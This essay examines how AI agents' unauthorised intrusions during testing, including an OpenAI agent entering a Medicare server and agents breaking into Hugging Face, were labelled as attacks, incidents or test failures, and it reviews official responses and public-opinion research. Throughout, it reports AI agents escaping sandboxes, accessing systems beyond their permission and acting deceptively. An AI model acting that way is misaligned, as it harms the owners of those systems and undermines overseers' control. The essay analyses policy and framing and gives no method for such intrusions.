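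The day before the hearing, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. So the main federal measure so far is voluntary. Outside auditors may still find problems that a company would rather not look for, but the audits' value will depend on those standards and on whether the public sees the results.

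### What the FBI and the Justice Department ruled out

American law enforcement officials used strong language about the cases but showed little interest in pursuing the developers. FBI Director Kash Patel called the issue "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in mid-September, but he wanted the bureau to focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Tucker reported on September 24 that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

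Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". It isn't clear from this statement whether he thinks OpenAI or Anthropic did. A White House executive order cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to get into computers illegally. That description fits a criminal using an AI tool much better than a company whose test went wrong.

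These statements are policy, so a later official could change them without changing the law. They are also weak evidence of what prosecutors are doing, because the FBI often investigates without announcing it. But companies can infer from them that careless testing is not the bureau's priority.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was firmer on civil claims, telling lawmakers that AI labs wanted to be exempt from liability and that he was against it. Tucker compares the coming fight to the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Bessent's position is consistent with the administration's dislike of regulation. If the government won't set rules in advance, the threat of lawsuits is one of the few things left to make companies careful. An exemption would remove that threat for attacks, accidents and failed tests.

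### The EU and the research exemption

The European Commission could question AI companies under existing law. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In October, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

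The Commission doesn't need to show that an attack took place to question a company's containment and testing, because a company can get both wrong without meaning harm. Whether the AI Act applies to testing at all is a harder question. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

Lawmakers have good reason to exempt work done before a model goes on the market. They want developers to discover what a model can do before selling it, and a company that risked a fine for every alarming test result might run fewer tests. OpenAI could invoke the exemption for both the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion and the experimental model in the Medicare case, even though nobody was testing the Medicare model's ability to hack.

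The opposing argument starts from Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate serious risks that may stem from the models' development as well as their use. It would be odd for the Act to require a dangerous test without also requiring the provider to run it safely. This argument is persuasive for a model already on sale, such as the commercial counterpart of the GPT-5.6 Sol version that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It is weaker for a model that will never be sold, because the duties generally apply to models on the market.

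The Commission might do better to investigate how the companies control risk in general than to treat each intrusion as a separate breach. But calling an event a "test" has legal consequences in the EU that it doesn't have under computer misuse law. A British or American court would ask whether the computer's owner had permitted the access. Under the AI Act, a company may avoid the rules by showing what stage of development its model had reached, whether or not the owner had given permission.

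### Police, regulators and repairs

A label does not by itself give officials any legal power. Police can investigate what a minister has called an incident, and a regulator can fine a company for what newspapers call an attack. But the label officials use does indicate which powers they are considering, and those powers serve different purposes.

| Label | Powers it points to | Where officials considered or used them | Outcome by early December 2026 |
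|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or hack | Police investigation and prosecution | Advice on a police referral in Australia, FBI and Justice Department statements | No penalties for OpenAI in Australia, no FBI investigation announced by late September |
| Incident | Reporting, audit and regulatory inquiry | Australian review, European Commission | Australian legislation planned for 2027, formal EU investigations reportedly close |
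| Faulty product | Lawsuits and liability rules | Hawley's proposals, Bessent's opposition to an exemption | No new federal liability law |
| Test failure | The developer's own repairs | White House commitments | Auditors due by December 31 |

Criminal investigators have the strongest tools for finding out what happened. With a warrant, police could obtain a company's private training records and internal messages. But the threat of prosecution makes people less willing to talk. Australian officials needed OpenAI's help to understand the breach, and they might have received less of it if police had been investigating.

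Reporting duties produce less evidence than prosecutions, but they produce it sooner, and they can cover failed attempts that no prosecutor would pursue. However, a company can't report an event until it notices it. OpenAI took almost two months to document the Medicare access, and no deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened that delay.

Developers can fix problems faster than any government can. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review and published new conditions for testers about five weeks later, while Australia's legislation will arrive in 2027 at the earliest. But a developer that has called an event a test failure will naturally fix the test. Anthropic's conditions, for example, don't cover ordinary research tasks like the one in the Medicare case.

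### Did the label cause the response?

The Australian government responded more strongly than the United States did, setting up a task force within days and promising a new regulator within two months. In the United States, politicians and reporters spoke of rogue agents and attacks all summer, Hugging Face suffered far more than Services Australia did, and the police had a complaint from the victim. This suggests that calling an event a hack is not enough to produce a strong official response. Several other explanations fit the difference between the two countries at least as well.

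Late notice is one of the better explanations for the Australian government's response. Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and the November announcement called the disclosure "inadequate". Much of the review's advice concerns reporting. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic notified the victims it could reach within days of finding its first cases. Neither disclosure gave officials the same reason to complain. But late notice can't explain everything the Australian government did, since prompt notice would not have settled whether OpenAI had broken the law.

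It also mattered that the victim was a government agency, because ministers had to answer for the Medicare portal in a way that no American official had to answer for Hugging Face. The opposition quickly used the breach against the government. The Queenslander's *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Jane Hume, the opposition's deputy leader, said the government knew of the breach only because OpenAI had told it. Agents targeted US government sites too, without a comparable federal response. This is only a partial comparison, because the researchers who studied records of that activity found no sign that agents had reached non-public information, although The Queenslander describes some of the sites as "infiltrated".

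The number of earlier cases explains less about Australia's first steps. Albanese said he hadn't known of "other occurrences" when he made his announcement. He presumably meant other government websites, since the Hugging Face intrusion had been international news for two months. A growing count may have influenced later responses. PM&C cites the subsequent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that more incidents are likely, and Hawley's hearing followed a summer of them. The kill switch bill, however, came after only one public case.

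The politicians' existing goals probably best explain why the two countries responded differently. Albanese had been arguing for AI standards since at least July, and he announced the Medicare incident in the same week that he urged the United Nations to keep humans in control of AI. When a reporter asked whether he had timed the announcement to help that argument, he said the timing was about establishing the facts. Hume, who had a political motive to accuse him, said she would always choose "cock-up" over conspiracy. Whatever the reason for the timing, the incident gave Albanese an example to support a law he was already planning. Trump attacked calls for restraint on AI in his own speech at the United Nations, and most Republicans at Hawley's hearing stayed close to Trump's position after hearing about the same intrusions.

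The countries are too few to separate these causes properly. The effect of a label is clearest in the first days inside Services Australia, where staff treated OpenAI's notice of a "security vulnerability" as an ordinary flaw to check and fix. If the email had opened by saying that an OpenAI agent had entered a government server without permission, staff would still have had to check the claim, but somebody would probably have called the minister that week.

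## What surveys and wording experiments show about public reaction

Services Australia's staff took their wording from OpenAI's email, but most other people got theirs from headlines, which called the same kind of event an attack, an accident or the work of "rogue" AI. Polls taken since July 2026 show that people mostly blame the companies and want outside rules. Each poll apparently used only one wording, so none can show whether the label changes what people want done. Older experiments on cyberattacks, crime and self-driving cars provide some hints.

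### Polls since July

In the poll that deals most directly with the intrusions, YouGov asked the British public who should be held most accountable after reports of AI systems "gaining unauthorised access" to outside computers "during internal testing". That description, from YouGov's write-up, is fairly neutral because it mentions both the missing permission and the test, but the write-up later refers to "rogue AI outbreaks".

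Fifty-six percent of respondents said the company that built and deployed the AI bore the most responsibility. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know. People over 65 were somewhat more likely to choose the researchers or engineers, at 21%.

These answers add up to 99%, so the AI itself was apparently not on the list. If respondents couldn't blame the AI, the poll can't show whether "rogue AI" headlines move blame onto it, which is one of the main complaints about them.

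YouGov also found 64% support for legal liability for damage caused by a company's AI, 61% for stricter regulation of testing, 42% for independent audits before deployment, and 24% for voluntary codes. All of these remedies would make sense whether the intrusions were attacks or accidents.

On September 25, two days after the Australian prime minister's announcement, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked whether people trusted AI companies to "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". This combines two questions, since a company could be good at keeping criminals away from its models but bad at stopping the models from breaking into systems during a test. A respondent who trusted the company on only one of these could not have answered accurately.

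American polls show how much a question's form can matter. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked which of two dangers worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous agents. The two results are compatible, since a person can worry about both. But a newspaper could report either that most Americans fear AI acting on its own or that only a third consider it the bigger danger, depending on which poll it cited.

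### Opinion before and after the disclosures

Polls from before and after July show little change in Americans' general view of AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's March finding that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At the end of September, the figure was 53%. These polls are a poor test of whether the summer's headlines changed people's views, though, because someone could be alarmed by the Hugging Face intrusion and still expect it to make no difference to their own daily life.

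Support for controls was also very high before the intrusion. In June, a month earlier, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. AI Policy Institute reports that voters' preference for binding standards held up across different framings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The questions were different, so the matching numbers are a coincidence, but support this high leaves little room for a more alarming label to increase it.

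Averages can also hide opposite changes within groups. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in August 2026, almost unchanged since late 2024. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. A label could similarly push two groups in opposite directions and seem to have no effect on the average.

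### Telling focus groups about Hugging Face

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing the effect of the story itself. It ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on dials as they heard a script in favor of AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares a round in late July with one in August.

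The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its sandbox, hacking others and acting deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the intrusion, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants now believed what they had dismissed as conjecture.

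The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the August script also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one about dehumanization, and it acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction. Different people may also have reacted differently to the same script. The firm was looking for messages that would win support for regulation.

In July, participants already supported all six policies they were asked about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Hugging Face story therefore seems to have changed people's fears more than their policy preferences.

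### When only the words change

Psychologists have tested the effect of labels more cleanly on other topics. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb. Students who heard that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated about 40 miles per hour on average, against about 32 for those who heard "contacted". In a second experiment, the researchers asked students a week later whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said they had, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

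If "attack" works like "smashed", readers may imagine more damage than an article describes. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether wording also changes the remedy people want. Their participants read about rising crime in a fictional city, in versions that gave the same statistics but called crime either a beast or a virus. Roughly three-quarters of the "beast" readers proposed more policing and punishment, compared with just over half of the "virus" readers.

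That would be a large effect for one word, and it may not be reliable. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated the experiment with changes and found no effect of the metaphor (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). So it would be unwise to assume that "rogue" or "attack" strongly influences policy preferences just because the word is vivid.

### Cyberattacks: the suspect, the certainty and the damage

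Political scientists have run many experiments on public reactions to cyberattacks, usually with a foreign state or terrorist group as the attacker. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, presented 2,025 Americans with hypothetical attacks. They varied the suspect and the certainty of the attribution, and measured support for economic, diplomatic and military responses.

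People were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but this depended on the suspect. When the facts were unclear, people relied on what they already thought of the accused, and they gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals. Respondents' own party also made a difference.

In the five days before OpenAI came forward, readers of the Hugging Face news could likewise imagine whichever culprit they found most plausible. Afterwards people argued instead about intent, which the experiment didn't vary. People who distrust AI companies might be quicker to assume bad intent, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

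Public reaction seems to depend heavily on the damage done. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross, Backhaus and colleagues (2022) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. The researchers traced the effect more to anger than to fear. None of the four main AI cases injured anybody, so calling them attacks may not be enough to make people want punishment.

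In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) varied the means of attack while keeping the consequences constant. Americans were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, so people evidently care about more than the amount of harm.

These findings are weak evidence of how the public would react to the AI cases. Retaliating against a state could start a war, whereas the usual proposals for an AI developer are fines, lawsuits and audits. The experiments also changed facts about the attack, so they don't show how people react when only the label changes.

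### Sharing blame with a machine

Epstein, Levine, Rand and colleagues (2020) studied language about AI directly in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, starting from a portrait made with AI that had sold at Christie's for about $432,000. In one experiment, they described an AI system either as a tool that people used or as an agent that created art by itself, then asked how much responsibility the people involved deserved.

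Describing the AI as an agent led participants to assign less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who developed it. The fear that humanlike language lets companies escape blame may therefore hold for companies that use an AI but not for those that develop it, perhaps because an independent machine makes people think about who made it that way. OpenAI was both user and developer in the Medicare portal incident, so the two effects might partly cancel out.

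In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault.

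Readers might therefore blame the machine if an article about Hugging Face mentions only the agents' actions, but blame people if it also mentions the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June. The parallel isn't exact, since the human in the car was a user and the staff worked for the developer. Still, it suggests that an article's choice of facts could matter as much as whether its headline contains the word "rogue".

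### The dispute over "rogue AI"

Coverage of the Medicare portal incident used the word "attack" inconsistently. The headline of Knox (2026), *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act*, attributes the attacks to OpenAI, while the article's summary attributes them to "rogue OpenAI agents". ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) does not use the word. Both articles make clear that a break-in occurred and that OpenAI's technology was responsible.

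People who object to "rogue" worry that it turns a company's failure into a story about a disobedient machine. The word also brings films to mind. As early as July 23, Nolan (2026), in *AI labs have a trust problem*, noted that some commentators were comparing the Hugging Face intrusion to *The Terminator*, and that some people thought it was a publicity stunt. Their suspicion makes some sense, because a story about an unstoppable model also advertises its capabilities.

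The opposite worry is that milder words hide an intrusion from its victims. For instance, Meta's spokesperson attributed its model's break-in to a "misconfiguration", in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). That explains how the model got online but not what it did afterwards, which a victim needs to know. A company that hears about a partner's misconfiguration has much less reason to search its logs and replace its passwords than one that hears about stolen credentials.

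There is little evidence for the first worry. YouGov's respondents mostly blamed the company, and Epstein and colleagues found that agent-like language could increase the developer's share of responsibility. Neither result rules the worry out, since YouGov apparently didn't offer the AI as an answer and Epstein and colleagues studied art. Services Australia's handling of OpenAI's email supports the second worry, but that is only one agency and one email.

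"Rogue" is also a more accurate word for the Hugging Face agents that knew they were out of bounds than for Claude Opus 4.7, which assumed it had permission.

Headline writers can avoid both dangers by giving the company, the act and the purpose in one line, as in "OpenAI's agent broke into a Medicare server while looking up a statistic."

### An experiment on the label

None of these polls and experiments varied how an AI agent's intrusion was labeled. A study that did so would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would write one short news report, based on the Medicare case but with a fictional company, and give randomly chosen groups the same report under different headlines.

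| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| No label | AI agent enters government health server without permission |
| Attack | AI agent attacks government health server |
| Accident | AI agent enters government health server by accident |
| Rogue AI | Rogue AI agent enters government health server |

Each participant would then divide 100 points of blame among the developer, its staff, the agent and the agency that ran the server. Participants would also say whether they wanted a criminal investigation, a fine, compulsory reporting, compensation or no action. The criminal investigation option is the most informative, because support for general safety rules is already so high that it has little room to rise. Half of each group could also read that the company had ignored an earlier warning, to test whether that fact affects answers more than the headline does.

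The sample would have to be larger than in an ordinary poll. Suppose 60% of people want an investigation after reading the unlabeled version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 for all four headlines. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split four ways, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Researchers should also decide in advance to compare political parties, because Democrats and Republicans have moved far in opposite directions.

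If the "rogue" headline moved points from the developer to the agent, the first worry would be justified. Testing the second worry requires security staff as participants, because they are the people who have to act on a notice. Researchers could give each participant a simulated inbox containing one of two emails about the same event. One email would report a vulnerability, and the other would report that the sender's agent had used it to enter the server. Researchers would then measure how long participants took to alert someone senior.
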